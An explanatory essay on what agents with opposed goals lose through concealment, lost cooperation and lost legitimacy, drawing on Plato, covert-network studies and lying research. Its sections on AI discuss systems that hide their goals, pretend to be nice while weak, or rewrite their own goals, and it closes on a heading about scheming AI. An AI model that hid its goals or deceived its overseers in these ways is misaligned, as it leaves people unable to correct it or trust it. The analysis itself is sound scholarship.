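# The costs of pursuing goals that others oppose: concealment, lost cooperation and lost legitimacy

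## The claim that opposed goals make an agent weaker

An opposed agent is a person, organisation or AI system whose goals many of those around it would resist if they knew about them. The term applies whether the goals are good or bad, so it covers both a smuggling ring and an underground newspaper in a dictatorship. Philosophers since Plato have argued over whether opposition puts such agents at a disadvantage, usually by asking whether injustice benefits those who practise it. The question has returned in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because much of the worry there is about a highly capable system with goals that people would reject if they understood them.

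The claim compares two agents with equal ability and resources in the same surroundings. The people around them accept one agent's goal and would reject the other's. According to the claim, the agent with the rejected goal will get less done because it has to hide the goal, go without willing help, or force people to go along. This handicap can be small, so a brilliant embezzler may well get further with his plans than a mediocre charity director gets with hers.

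"Gets less done" is hard to define when agents have different goals. A smuggler and the founder of a hospital are trying to produce different things, so there is no common scale for judging who did better. Comparing how much power each ends up with works only up to a point. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes from a formal analysis that it is not always possible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing something substantive about its final goals.

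A cleaner comparison keeps the goal fixed and changes only other people's attitude to it. Let A be what the agent would achieve, measured by its own goal, if nobody objected to that goal, and let B be what it achieves when others object or would object if they knew. Both are measured in the same units, such as crates of cigarettes. The claim is that B is smaller than A, and the cost of being opposed is the difference, A − B. Researchers can't observe A for an agent that meets opposition, so they have to estimate it, usually from similar agents who met less resistance. Those agents usually differ in other ways too, which makes the estimate less reliable.

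### The three costs

Concealment cost is the time, information, action and resources an agent gives up to keep others from learning its goals. For example, a hairdresser might plan to leave her salon and take the clients with her. To keep the plan secret, she makes her phone calls from the car, avoids asking the colleague who knows about local rents, and passes up a good shopfront because viewing it during working hours would raise questions.

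Lost cooperation is the help, trade and recruits an agent would have had if others did not object to its goals. Suppose a farmer wants to run a motocross track on his land and tells everyone so. The neighbour refuses to sell him the strip he needs for access, the local contractor turns the job down because he has customers in the village, and nobody volunteers to marshal the races. The farmer can still build the track, but he has to hire a firm from further away and pay more.

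An agent has legitimacy when other people believe it has a right to its power and so comply without being paid or forced. If it loses legitimacy, it has to pay or force them. For example, if the chair of a residents' association steers repair contracts to his cousin's firm and the owners find out, people who used to pay their service charge on request now pay only after a solicitor's letter. Only agents that need others to obey them can be weakened in this way. The farmer governs nobody, so he can lose any amount of goodwill without losing legitimacy.

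### Immoral, opposed, and known to be opposed

An immoral goal, an opposed goal and a goal known to be opposed are different things, though people often treat them as the same. Whether a goal is immoral depends on the goal itself, but it counts as opposed if other people would object on learning of it. The opposition is known only once those people have found out what the agent wants, so that everyone involved is aware that they object.

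Whether a goal is immoral, whether others oppose it and whether their opposition weakens the agent are separate questions. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, give the prohibition of slavery as an example of moral progress since the ancient Greeks. An Athenian slave owner pursued an immoral end that his fellow citizens accepted, so he could borrow, trade and hold office without hiding it. The people he owned objected, but they had few means of punishing him. Opposition weakens an agent only to the extent that its opponents can withhold help or inflict harm. Anyone who helped those slaves escape had a good goal but faced all the difficulties of pursuing an opposed one.

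These costs arise because others oppose an agent's goals, and some arise only once that opposition is open. Whether immoral goals also meet more opposition is a separate question. Much depends on the answer, including Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption that any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence is also available to a human group with similar resources.

| | Others would accept the goal | Others would reject the goal |
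|---|---|---|
| **The goal is open** | None of the three costs | Lost cooperation, and lost legitimacy if the agent needs people to obey it |
| **The goal is hidden** | Concealment cost, plus the help that people would have given had they known | Concealment cost, plus the risk of exposure, which brings on the costs of an open, rejected goal |

People hide acceptable goals when they wrongly expect others to object. An employee who studies for a new qualification in secret, at a firm that would have paid the fees, needlessly goes to the trouble of hiding it.

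For an agent whose goal others would reject, the table offers a choice between costs. If the hairdresser keeps her secret, she keeps her wages, her clients and her colleagues' goodwill until the day she leaves. She avoids the lost cooperation and pays in concealment instead. It would therefore be a mistake to add up everything that opposition could cost her. Write H for the cost of hiding, p for the chance of exposure and S for the further loss if exposure comes. Write L for the cost of proceeding openly without willing help, and F for the cost of proceeding by force. An agent that picks the cheapest route loses

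A − B = min(H + pS, L, F).

In an invented example, an agent would achieve 100 if nobody objected to its goal. Hiding the goal would reduce this by 15 and carry a one-in-five chance of exposure, which would reduce it by another 60, so the expected loss from hiding is 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27. Going without help would reduce it by 40, and using force would reduce it by 55. The agent hides because 27 is the smallest of the three losses. Adding them together gives 122, which is more than the agent had to lose, because the sum counts all three options when the agent uses only one.

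The formula assumes that an agent either hides its goal from everyone or is open with everyone, but real agents mix the two. A smuggling ring hides from customs officers but is frank with its drivers, so it spends money on secrecy and also pays the drivers extra for the risk. Hiding a goal also preserves other people's help with everything else. If the hairdresser hides her plan to open a salon, her colleagues will go on covering her shifts, but they can't help her look for premises.

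### Two arguments from Plato

Plato's *Republic* gives each side of the dispute an argument that people still use. In Book I the sophist Thrasymachus maintains that injustice is stronger and more profitable than justice. He has in mind men who can subjugate whole cities, not petty thieves. Socrates asks him whether a city, an army or a band of thieves could accomplish anything together if its members wronged one another, and Thrasymachus admits that they could not. Socrates argues that injustice breeds hatred and faction, and that people who hate each other cannot act together. He concludes that when wicked men have accomplished something together, some justice among them must have kept them from wronging one another, and that wholly unjust men would be "completely incapable of effective action".

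This is a good argument that thieves must deal fairly with one another. It doesn't show that they must treat anyone else fairly, and a gang with strict rules for dividing the loot can go on robbing for years. John Locke, whom the translator Paul Shorey cites in a note on the passage, thought that robbers keep such principles only as rules of convenience within their own communities. Socrates also tries to apply the argument to a single person, whom injustice is supposed to set at war with himself. That step is much weaker, because it requires treating one mind as a group of rival parts, and a single-minded villain is not hard to imagine.

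The argument does show that being untrustworthy weakens an agent, because an agent that will betray anyone, and whose partners can tell what it is like, will soon have no partners. But being untrustworthy is different from having a goal that outsiders reject, since smugglers can be loyal to each other and a charity worker can be treacherous.

In Book II Glaucon complains that Thrasymachus gave in too soon, and rebuilds the case. He tells of a Lydian shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then describes a perfectly unjust man who hides his crimes by skill instead of magic. This man commits the greatest wrongs while enjoying the greatest reputation for justice. In Glaucon's account he gets public office, a wife from any family he likes, good marriages for his children,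 partnerships with whomever he chooses, and victory in his lawsuits. He grows rich, helps his friends, harms his enemies and makes splendid sacrifices to the gods. Glaucon contrasts him with a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be unjust, and who is tortured on the rack and then crucified.

In the table's terms, the unjust man has a hidden goal that others would reject, and he loses nothing by concealing it. He keeps all the cooperation and legitimacy of an honest citizen. The just man suffers for a goal he does not have, so the pair shows that rewards and penalties depend on what others believe about an agent.

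The argument depends on that zero, which Glaucon simply stipulates. He wants Socrates to show that justice is good in itself, so he needs reputation out of the way. Yet even his unjust man gives up some of what he wants. Like a first-rate pilot or physician, he knows what is possible in his art, attempts that and lets the rest go. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus then raises the objection that a wrongdoer cannot easily stay hidden for ever. He replies that no great thing is easy, and that wrongdoers can organise societies and political clubs to help them hide, and find teachers who train people to sway the assembly and the courts. All that takes time and money. It also returns to the argument of Book I, because a man who relies on a club to protect his secrets needs its members to keep faith with him.

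### Why intelligence does not remove the problem

The claim may seem to conflict with the orthogonality thesis, a standard premise in discussions of AI risk. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines the thesis as the view that a mind's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so a brilliant mind and a dim one could want nearly anything. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and one of his examples is a mind that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for some exceptions, such as a mind that wants to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are easy to build. Muehlhauser and Bostrom point out that humans already vary in this way, since some intelligent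 people are immoral and some unintelligent people are thoroughly decent.

None of this contradicts the claim that opposition weakens an agent. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals a mind of a given intelligence can have, whereas opposition weakens an agent when it acts among others who care what it is doing. Two equally gifted lawyers can take up any causes they like, but one may find fewer witnesses willing to testify because of the cause she chose. Bostrom thinks agents normally have reason to keep their final goals unchanged, but he lists exceptions. An agent might miss out on beneficial deals if potential partners cannot trust it to keep its side of the bargain, and others may have preferences about what its goals are. In both cases, the agent could lose cooperation because of what it wants.

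Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* challenges the claim more directly. It holds that a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser suffers no day-to-day disadvantage against an agent with any other goal, and can work out as well as anyone when the best policy is to "Pretend to be nice (for now)". Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay humans a fortune for every paperclip. If the humans could work out how to make a great many, a mind that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at it. But this compares the maximiser with paid humans pursuing the same end, and both would meet the same resistance once others learned how the plan would affect them. The thought experiment gives a reason to think that a strange goal need not impair an agent's reasoning, but not that pretending to be nice has no drawbacks.

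An agent that pretends to share others' goals also risks being caught. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe a fictional AI that cares only about paperclips and has begun to frighten its programmers. It considers pretending to care about them but calculates that it would be too likely to get caught. Instead it rewrites its utility function, the formal statement of what it wants, to give paperclips and the programmers' wishes equal weight. It later includes the rest of humanity as well, which reduces the weight on paperclips to a third of the total. The story is not evidence about real systems, but it adds an option missing from the table. An agent can escape opposition by sacrificing part of its goal.

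Miller and colleagues conclude that such cases refute a strong orthogonality thesis, on which any intelligence can go with any goal in any environment. They do not reject a weak thesis, on which each pairing is possible in some environment, and the claim about opposition needs only this weak version. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more broadly that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, while evolved intelligence is bound up with what an organism needs to survive and flourish. That may be right about organisms, but it does not settle what engineers could build. If it also holds for AI, highly capable agents with bizarre goals will be rarer than many people fear, though any that did exist would face the same opposition.

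How much opposition weakens an agent depends heavily on how powerful the others around it are. Miller and colleagues expect an AI to make some changes to its goals when a few others are strong enough to matter, and it might abandon nearly all of its original goals among many closely matched rivals. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it need not worry about how they treat it. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi and behaves well because good behaviour gets it more digits. It would stop cooperating as soon as it expected more digits from destroying humanity, so opposition restrains such a system only while it would lose output if people stopped cooperating with it.

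## What secrecy costs an organisation

A person who hides a goal alone only has to control her own behaviour, but members of a group also have to tell each other what to do, and outsiders may intercept their messages or learn of them later from an arrested member. The group can reduce this danger by communicating less, but then its work suffers. Researchers call this the trade-off between secrecy and efficiency. They have studied it mainly in criminal gangs, terrorist groups and illegal protest movements, where police files and court cases leave some record of who dealt with whom.

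Suppose twelve people produce an underground newspaper in a dictatorship. To limit the damage if the police arrest one of them, the writers never meet the printer, and everything between them goes through a courier who visits once a week. If page three is missing, the printer can't ring anyone, so he has to wait a week or print without it.

The group also keeps few written records. It has no list of readers, so when the woman who delivers to the northern suburbs falls ill, nobody else knows where to deliver. Mistakes last longer because the people who notice them are rarely in touch with anyone who could correct them. A reader who spots the wrong date for a strike has no address to write to, and the paper may print the same date again.

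The editor of an underground newspaper has trouble checking what the rest of the group does. A courier may report that she delivered 300 copies even though she burned half of them after seeing a checkpoint, and the editor has no safe way to check with the readers. When the press breaks down, the group can't advertise for a mechanic or appeal to the public for money. It has to approach people one at a time, and any of them might be an informer.

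### Leaders who cannot check on their members

Terrorist leaders have the same difficulty with their subordinates, which Shapiro examines in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). The book draws on case studies, terrorists' internal documents and agency theory, the part of economics that deals with getting work out of people whom an employer can't fully observe. An ordinary firm handles this with accounts, supervisors and, if necessary, the courts. A terrorist leader can't sue a subordinate who misspends the group's money, and if he demands receipts, the police could find them.

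Boing Boing (2013), summarising an article by Shapiro, reports that successful leaders from the IRA to al-Qaeda kept detailed records of who was getting paid, what members were planning and how they spent the money. Because of these records, a leader's capture often led to the collapse of the organisation. Leaders took that risk because uncontrolled spending and overlapping attacks that damaged the cause seemed worse.

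The evidence probably overrepresents groups that kept many records, because historians have less to study from groups that didn't. It still shows that some leaders considered losing control so damaging that they gave up a good deal of security to avoid it.

### How many links a secret group should have

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, ask which pattern of communication best balances secrecy against coordination. They model a group as a network in which a link joins two members who communicate directly. They treat the choice of network as a bargain between two imaginary negotiators, one who cares only about secrecy and one who cares only about the flow of information. The solution is the network with the highest product of its secrecy and information scores, so a network that scores very low on either has a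 product close to zero.

In a star of five members, one member (the hub) deals with each of the other four, who never deal with each other. In a ring of five, each member deals with two neighbours. The average path length is the number of links a message must cross between two members, averaged over all ten pairs. In the star, the four pairs that include the hub are one link apart and the other six are two apart, so the average is (4 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 10 = 1.6. In the ring, five pairs are one link apart and five are two apart, so the average is 1.5.

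Suppose the police arrest one member, who gives away everyone she deals with directly. Arresting the hub of the star exposes all five members, while arresting anyone else exposes only that member and the hub. In the ring, any arrest exposes three members. In the score, information is 1 divided by the average path length, and secrecy is the fraction of the group still hidden after one arrest.

| | Star | Ring |
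|---|---|---|
| Links | 4 | 5 |
| Average path length | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Members exposed by one arrest | 5 for the hub, 2 for anyone else | 3 |
| Average exposed if every member is equally likely to be caught | 2.6 | 3 |
| Information | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| Secrecy | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Information × secrecy | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The star scores higher than the ring only while the hub is as hard to catch as every other member. The hub handles the most messages, so the police may well find her first. If they are twice as likely to catch her as any other member, the average number exposed in the star rises to 3 and its score falls to 0.25, below the ring's.

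If all five members deal with each other directly, messages travel as fast as they can, but one arrest exposes everybody, so the group scores zero. If an arrested member has only a one-in-ten chance of giving away each contact, the fully linked group scores 0.72, against 0.48 for the star and 0.51 for the ring. Secrecy then barely restricts communication, because members can speak freely to one another.

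Larger groups follow a similar pattern. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) lists the best network shapes: everyone linked to everyone when the risk of detection is low, a star when outsiders can intercept messages but all members are alike, and rings, wheels and cells when central members are in more danger. In *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020), a leader designs the network and chooses her hiding place in it. The best network for her is either a ring or a well-connected core with other members around its edge, depending on how much she values security over efficiency.

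### Information that builds trust

In these models, members do as they have agreed. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), in *How to Organize Crime*, start from the fact that criminals often can't rely on that, because a criminal organisation has to sustain itself without contracts or courts. Sharing information inside the organisation can build trust, but it also makes the group more vulnerable to the police.

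Telling a smuggler your secrets can make him more reliable. Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013) gives an explanation that goes back to Thomas Schelling and Diego Gambetta, who wrote about cooperation among criminals. When two people each know about a violent act by the other, each can threaten to use the information if their relationship breaks down. Schelling compared this to the right to be sued, which is valuable in business because it gives other people a reason to believe your promises.

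Suppose two smugglers each have a 10 per cent chance of arrest this year, and neither knows anything damaging about the other. If they exchange incriminating details, and the police get those details out of whichever one they catch, the risk to each rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent. The exchange makes sense only if the trust it creates is worth the extra nine percentage points of risk.

The two smugglers could instead both confide in a boss who tells them nothing about himself. If the police have a 2 per cent chance of catching the boss, each smuggler's risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 11.8 per cent, and the boss's stays at 2 per cent. That is a good reason to put the person who is hardest to catch at the top. But the smugglers then have no hold over the boss, who can cheat them much more safely than they can cheat him.

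Baccara and Bar-Isaac use the trade-off to explain why some criminal groups are hierarchies and others consist of small cells. In a follow-up, *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (2008), they note that a group's vulnerability depends on the authorities' resources, strategy and interrogation methods. Secrecy can therefore hamper one group much more than another with the same goal and skill if different police forces are pursuing them.

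### The suffragettes go underground

Claims about what secrecy costs are hard to test because a group that hides well leaves little for researchers to study. The campaign for women's votes in Britain is one of the better cases because the suffragettes broke the law openly for years before they began to hide. Crossley, Edwards and colleagues (2012), in *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off*, used a handwritten Home Office file that lists 1,214 people and their 1,992 court appearances between 1906 and 1914. They linked people who had appeared in court together, since that meant the police had arrested them in the same action.

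For most of the campaign, the suffragettes wanted the police to arrest them. They kept their plans secret beforehand but often waited at the scene afterwards, because trials brought publicity and the imprisonment of respectable women won sympathy. Donations and new memberships rose greatly after each of the first three escalations. By 1913 some suffragettes were planting bombs and burning buildings, and the longer sentences for these offences made arrest much less worthwhile. That year Parliament also passed the "Cat and Mouse Act", which let prisons release hunger strikers and take them back once they had recovered. Some women went on the run, including one who got past the policeman watching her house by swapping clothes with a male visitor and leaving arm in arm with his wife.

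Crossley and colleagues divided the campaign into five phases, the last of them covering 1913 and 1914.

| Phase | People tried | Average links per person | Centralisation | Average path length | Share of people in the largest connected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 58 | 48% | 1.73 | 97% |
| 2 | 404 | 57 | 34% | 2.28 | 91% |
| 3 | 175 | 92 | 35% | 1.46 | 95% |
| 4 | 434 | 40 | 23% | 2.40 | 93% |
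| 5 (1913–14) | 328 | 9 | 14% | 3.57 | 52% |

Centralisation here measures how concentrated the links are on a few people. In the final phase the average person had nine links instead of forty or more, and almost half the people were outside the largest connected group. Most of them belonged to small, tight clusters that seem to have acted independently, although there is no sign that anyone planned this.

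The drop in links exaggerates the change somewhat. If the police arrest fifty women at one demonstration and try them together, each gains 49 links, while a pair of arsonists can gain only one each. Much of the fall therefore reflects a move from crowds to small teams. That move is partly a cost of secrecy, since a crowd can't stay anonymous, but it is weak evidence of how often the women spoke to each other. The file also leaves out anyone who escaped arrest, and the main suffragette organisation had expelled some of its key organisers, which may have weakened coordination regardless of secrecy. Crossley and colleagues found that the average number of links also fell among the 75 people who were in court both before and during the last phase, from 10 to about 3.

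When the suffragettes went underground, they gave up the deliberate arrests that had brought in money and members, and their groups had fewer ways to act together. They remained active, however. Their attacks became more serious, and the number of separate court sessions rose considerably in the last phase, even though more of them were trying to avoid arrest. It is impossible to tell from court records whether these losses delayed the vote. The campaign ended when war broke out in 1914, and women got the vote on the same terms as men in 1928.

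### When secret groups centralise

The suffragettes fit the usual prediction that secret networks will be sparse and have no obvious centre, but price-fixers in the American electrical industry fit it less well. Employees of General Electric, Westinghouse and other manufacturers faced charges of conspiring between 1956 and 1959 to fix equipment prices, in a business that Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy* puts at $1.7 billion a year. According to Open Science ASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*, the case involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines, and Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner's 1993 study analysed three of the conspiracies, those in switchgear, transformers and turbines.

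How much the conspirators needed to discuss depended on the product. Firms that sell a standard item can agree on a price list and then need little further contact, but a large turbine built to order requires new talks for each contract. Baker and Faulkner found that the conspiracies in switchgear and transformers, which involved little information, were less centralised than the one in turbines, which involved a lot. They argue that a loose network suits either secrecy or complex work, but not both at once. According to Crossley and colleagues' account of the argument, a group that needs both must have its senior executives meet face to face to make complicated decisions in secret.

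It isn't clear how much the conspirators gained from this effort. A study by the FTC, the American competition regulator, cites a simulation in which the conspiracy raised turbine prices by about nine per cent, but the researcher who ran it had earlier found no significant link between the conspirators' meetings and prices. Even if the gain was small, secrecy may not be the reason, because price-fixers also cheat on each other and attract new competitors.

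Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit offered a different explanation in 2007, based on how soon a group needs results. They compared a drug-trafficking network with a map of the people involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Traffickers want their money quickly, so they accept a more centralised network that gets results sooner. The hijackers' group could wait years to carry out one operation, so it could keep its members apart. *Analyzing covert social network foundation behind terrorism disaster* (2007) summarises the finding as groups having more security-minded structures when they have longer to complete their task.

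The idea is sensible, but it rests on two networks that differed in much besides their timetables. The map of the hijackers' network included only people whom the authorities had publicly identified. Intercepted conversations can give a much fuller picture. In *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network*, Morselli and Petit (2007) used police transcripts to reconstruct a Montreal smuggling operation. For two years the police listened to the smugglers, who had to keep talking to do business. The police seized 11 shipments in that time and arrested nobody until the end.

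Crossley and colleagues doubt that criminals and political activists differ as sharply as this. Activists need money too, and the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland, robbed banks and smuggled goods to get it. Activists also often have to react quickly to their opponents. If the pressure for quick results makes drug traffickers centralise, it should sometimes make political movements centralise too.

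Much of the disagreement arises because researchers worry about different dangers. Those who expect sparse networks focus on what happens after an arrest, when a prisoner with few contacts can do little harm. Those who expect a strong centre focus on preventing the arrest. Every handover of a message or package is a risk, and a hub who deals with everyone directly keeps handovers few. A group in a city full of informers has more reason to worry about the first arrest, while a group that has already lost members has more reason to limit the damage from the next one.

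A group's structure may also have little to do with secrecy. Leeson and Rogers (2012), in *Organizing Crime*, argue that criminals form hierarchies in trades that newcomers can easily enter, because a boss can enforce collusion. Where entry is harder, they say, the gains from collusion are smaller and don't justify the risk that the boss will take the profits for himself.

Real groups also have trouble adopting the structure that would suit them. The Provisional IRA introduced cells in the 1970s to improve its security, but its South Armagh brigade, which was among the most effective and the hardest to penetrate, refused to change. Elsewhere, members of different cells had cousins and neighbours in common, and in many places everyone knew who belonged, so reorganising could not undo the ties between members. Crossley later wrote that the structure of secret networks varies with their strategies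 and working conditions, which is much more cautious than the claim that secrecy produces one typical structure.

### How long a large group can keep a secret

However a group arranges its members, each person who knows the secret might give it away. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to quantify this risk. He wanted to show that certain conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, would have needed too many people to stay quiet. His model assumes that every member has the same small chance of leaking in a given year, that members leak independently, and that one leak exposes everybody.

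Write r for the chance that one member leaks in a year, N for the number of members and t for the number of years. The chance that at least one member leaks in a year is q = 1 − (1 − r)^N, and the chance of exposure by year t is

E = 1 − exp(−t × q).

For his main results, Grimes used his lowest estimate of the chance that any one member exposes the secret in a given year, about 4 in a million. At that rate, the chance of exposure over five years is about 2 per cent with 1,000 members and about 18 per cent with 10,000. His highest estimate is 60 times as large, and would raise the five-year chance with 1,000 members to about two-thirds.

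| Members | Exposed within five years, r = 0.00000409 | Exposed within five years, r = 0.000245 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

Grimes writes in his abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, but this looks right only at the higher leak rate. At the low rate he prefers, a group of 1,000 has a 98 per cent chance of staying secret for five years.

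Because q is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the formula oddly implies that even a conspiracy of ten million people would take about three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. This explains why Grimes gets similar lifetimes for a faked moon landing, with 411,000 participants (3.7 years), and a suppressed cure for cancer, with 714,000 (3.2 years). The limit on q makes little difference for groups of a few thousand.

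Five weeks after publishing the paper, Grimes issued a *Correction* (2016). His original equations were wrong for groups whose membership changes over time, such as a plot whose members gradually die off. In those equations, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. The corrected version adds up the risk year by year. It does not change the results for groups of constant size, including the figures in the table above.

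The leak rate is the weakest part of the model. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. In each case he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret emerged. This sample leaves out secrets that were never exposed, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often secrets leak.

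The error could be large. In a hypothetical set of 100 secret groups, each has 1,000 members and lasts ten years. Five are exposed, all after five years, and the other 95 are never discovered. Across all 100 groups, r is about 5 in a million. A researcher who applied Grimes's method to any one of the five exposed groups would estimate r at about 149 in a million, almost thirty times too high.

Grimes acknowledges that using exposed cases might bias his estimate upwards, but he makes other assumptions that push it down. For example, he counts all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as knowing about the surveillance programme, when most of them probably didn't. Assuming that more people kept the secret for the same number of years lowers the estimated leak rate per person. The two errors may cancel out, but nobody can check without knowing how many secrets are still safe. Hagen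 (2022) makes this point in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, who notes that it is impossible to give an example of an undiscovered secret, however many there are. Grimes used the same low rate in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), so those results have the same problem.

The finding that risk rises with the number of people who know is more reliable, because it holds whatever the true leak rate is. A group that wants to lower its risk can tell fewer people, and Grimes thinks that secrets last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. This limits what a secret organisation can attempt. If a job needs 10,000 people who understand its purpose, the leaders can accept a much higher risk of exposure, or they can divide the work so that most of them don't know what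 it is for. Workers who don't know what a job is for are bad at noticing when it is going wrong, so dividing the work lowers the risk of exposure but causes more of the mistakes that trouble the underground newspaper.

Hagen also objects that a plot can be exposed without having failed. Many plots need to stay secret only until they have succeeded. The Tuskegee study went on for 25 years after it became unethical, until a whistleblower ended it. A leak may not even expose the plot. Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who revealed the FBI's forensic failings, wrote several hundred letters about them to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, but they ignored him.

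## What hiding a goal costs a single mind, human or artificial

A person who tells nobody about her goal avoids most of the troubles of a secret organisation. She has no courier to wait for and no accomplice who might talk to the police. But she still has to put effort into deceiving people, and she has to pass up anything that an innocent person in her position wouldn't do.

The lost opportunities can be large even when hiding the goal takes almost no effort. A bookkeeper might plan to empty her employer's account and disappear in five years, when the firm will be holding £200,000 for a new building. Until then she pays every invoice correctly. Nobody asks whether she is planning a theft, so she doesn't have to lie. She could also take £500 a month, with a 2 per cent chance each month that the auditor notices. Over 60 months, the chance that he notices at least once is 1 − 0.98^60, or about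 70 per cent, so she gives up the £30,000 that she would have taken if nobody minded.

The cost of hiding a goal, H in the formula for an opposed agent's losses, is the effort of hiding it plus the opportunities lost as a result. Psychologists have mostly measured the effort.

### How much effort lying takes

A liar has to make up an answer, keep the real one in mind so that she doesn't let it slip, and watch whether her listener believes her. If this takes more mental work than telling the truth, lies should take longer than true answers.

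*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 studies, with 3,307 participants, in which a computer timed both the lies and the true answers of the same people. Lying took 115 milliseconds longer on average than telling the truth. The gap was 180 milliseconds in tests where a cue, such as the colour of the question, told people whether to lie. It was only 49 milliseconds in tests where people denied recognising something, such as a detail of a mock crime. Those tests are closer to what someone with a hidden goal has to do.

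To compare studies, Suchotzki and colleagues divided the average delay by how much the delay varied from person to person. The result was 1.26, or 1.05 after correcting for studies that probably went unpublished because they found little. If the delays follow a bell curve, 1.05 means that about 85 per cent of people are slower when they lie. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues pooled 21 studies, 11 of them unpublished, in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying* and also consistently found that telling the truth was faster.

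The effect is therefore reliable, but the time lost is tiny. Someone who told 200 lies a day would lose 23 seconds. The delay could matter more by giving the liar away, but in ordinary speech it is a weak clue. *Lying Takes Time* cites two earlier reviews of interview studies, which found standardised differences in response time of only 0.02 and 0.13. In many of those studies researchers used stopwatches and asked few questions, so they could easily have missed a gap of a tenth of a second. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* summarises another review, of 41 studies of speech, which found a difference of 0.18.

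Motivation seems to reduce the extra time people take to lie. The delay was smaller, though still large, in studies where experimenters told people to lie as convincingly as possible or to try to beat the test. Motivated liars may concentrate harder, or they may slow their true answers to disguise the difference. Only six studies offered money or another reward for lying well, which is too few to show whether rewards matter, and no experimenter can match the stakes for a spy who faces prison.

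The evidence on whether practice makes lying easier is weaker. Suchotzki and colleagues could only check whether the delay was smaller in studies with more questions, and it wasn't. In *When deception becomes easy* (2015), some participants lied often and others mostly told the truth. Lies took 1,577 milliseconds on average and true answers 1,410. When a cue came with the question, the frequent liars were still slower to lie than to tell the truth, by about as much as everyone else. Neither paper tested the effect of telling the same lie for years.

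In most of these studies, the experimenters also tell people when to lie, whereas a person with a hidden goal decides for herself. Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, had people name the colour of a square or claim that it was a different colour. Lying slowed people less when they chose to lie than when the experimenters directed them to, and more when they had two or three possible lies to pick from instead of one. A liar who settles on one cover story in advance should therefore have an easier time than the average participant in these studies.

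People who know how a test works can close most of the gap in response time between their lies and their true answers. In 17 studies whose participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, the standardised difference fell to 0.13, which could easily be chance. Lying can still take effort in these cases, because a person who hides the delay by slowing down her true answers spends the extra time on every answer.

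### Living with a secret

Timing a short answer shows little about the work of keeping a story straight for years, and nothing about the hours when nobody is asking questions. Slepian (2022) estimates that about 97 per cent of people have at least one secret. The average person has as many as 13, including five they have never told anyone.

Slepian, Chun and Mason (2017), in *The Experience of Secrecy*, ran ten studies covering more than 13,000 secrets. They define secrecy as an intention to hide something, so a man who gambles away his savings on a work trip has a secret as soon as he decides to hide the loss from his wife, even before he gets home. Participants' minds wandered to their secrets about twice as often as they had to hide them, according to Scientific American, and 2.5 times as often in a study that followed people over time, according to The Psychologist. The more often people's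 minds wandered to a secret, the lower the well-being they reported, but having to hide it more often made no further difference.

This may be because someone who keeps a secret through an awkward conversation has done what she set out to do, whereas a secret that keeps coming back to mind may feel like a sign that something is wrong (Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky, 2019).

These studies mainly measure whether people feel worse, not whether they get less done. Mind-wandering does interfere with the task at hand, but Slepian and colleagues also cite evidence that people whose minds wander to an unfinished plan are more likely to take a later chance to carry it out. If the bookkeeper often thinks about the building fund while she washes up, she may be less happy but better prepared to act on her plan when she gets the chance.

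Losing other people's help is easier to connect to results. Slepian (2024) notes in *The New Psychology of Secrecy* that people who keep a secret deprive themselves of others' support and advice. The hairdresser who can't ask a colleague about rents may sign a bad lease, however well she lies.

How much a secret weighs on someone also depends on its subject. Slepian reports that people feel most ashamed of secrets they consider immoral, so someone who sees nothing wrong with his drug use may feel no shame about it. Pleasant secrets, such as a planned marriage proposal, often energize people. He warns that cause and effect are hard to separate, since people in unhappy relationships may brood more over what they hide from their partners.

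Nobody knows whether AI systems have anything like shame or loneliness, so these findings are a poor guide to how secrecy would affect them. An AI system hiding a goal would still have to do the extra work of deceiving people and give up opportunities that might expose it.

### What a scheming AI would pay

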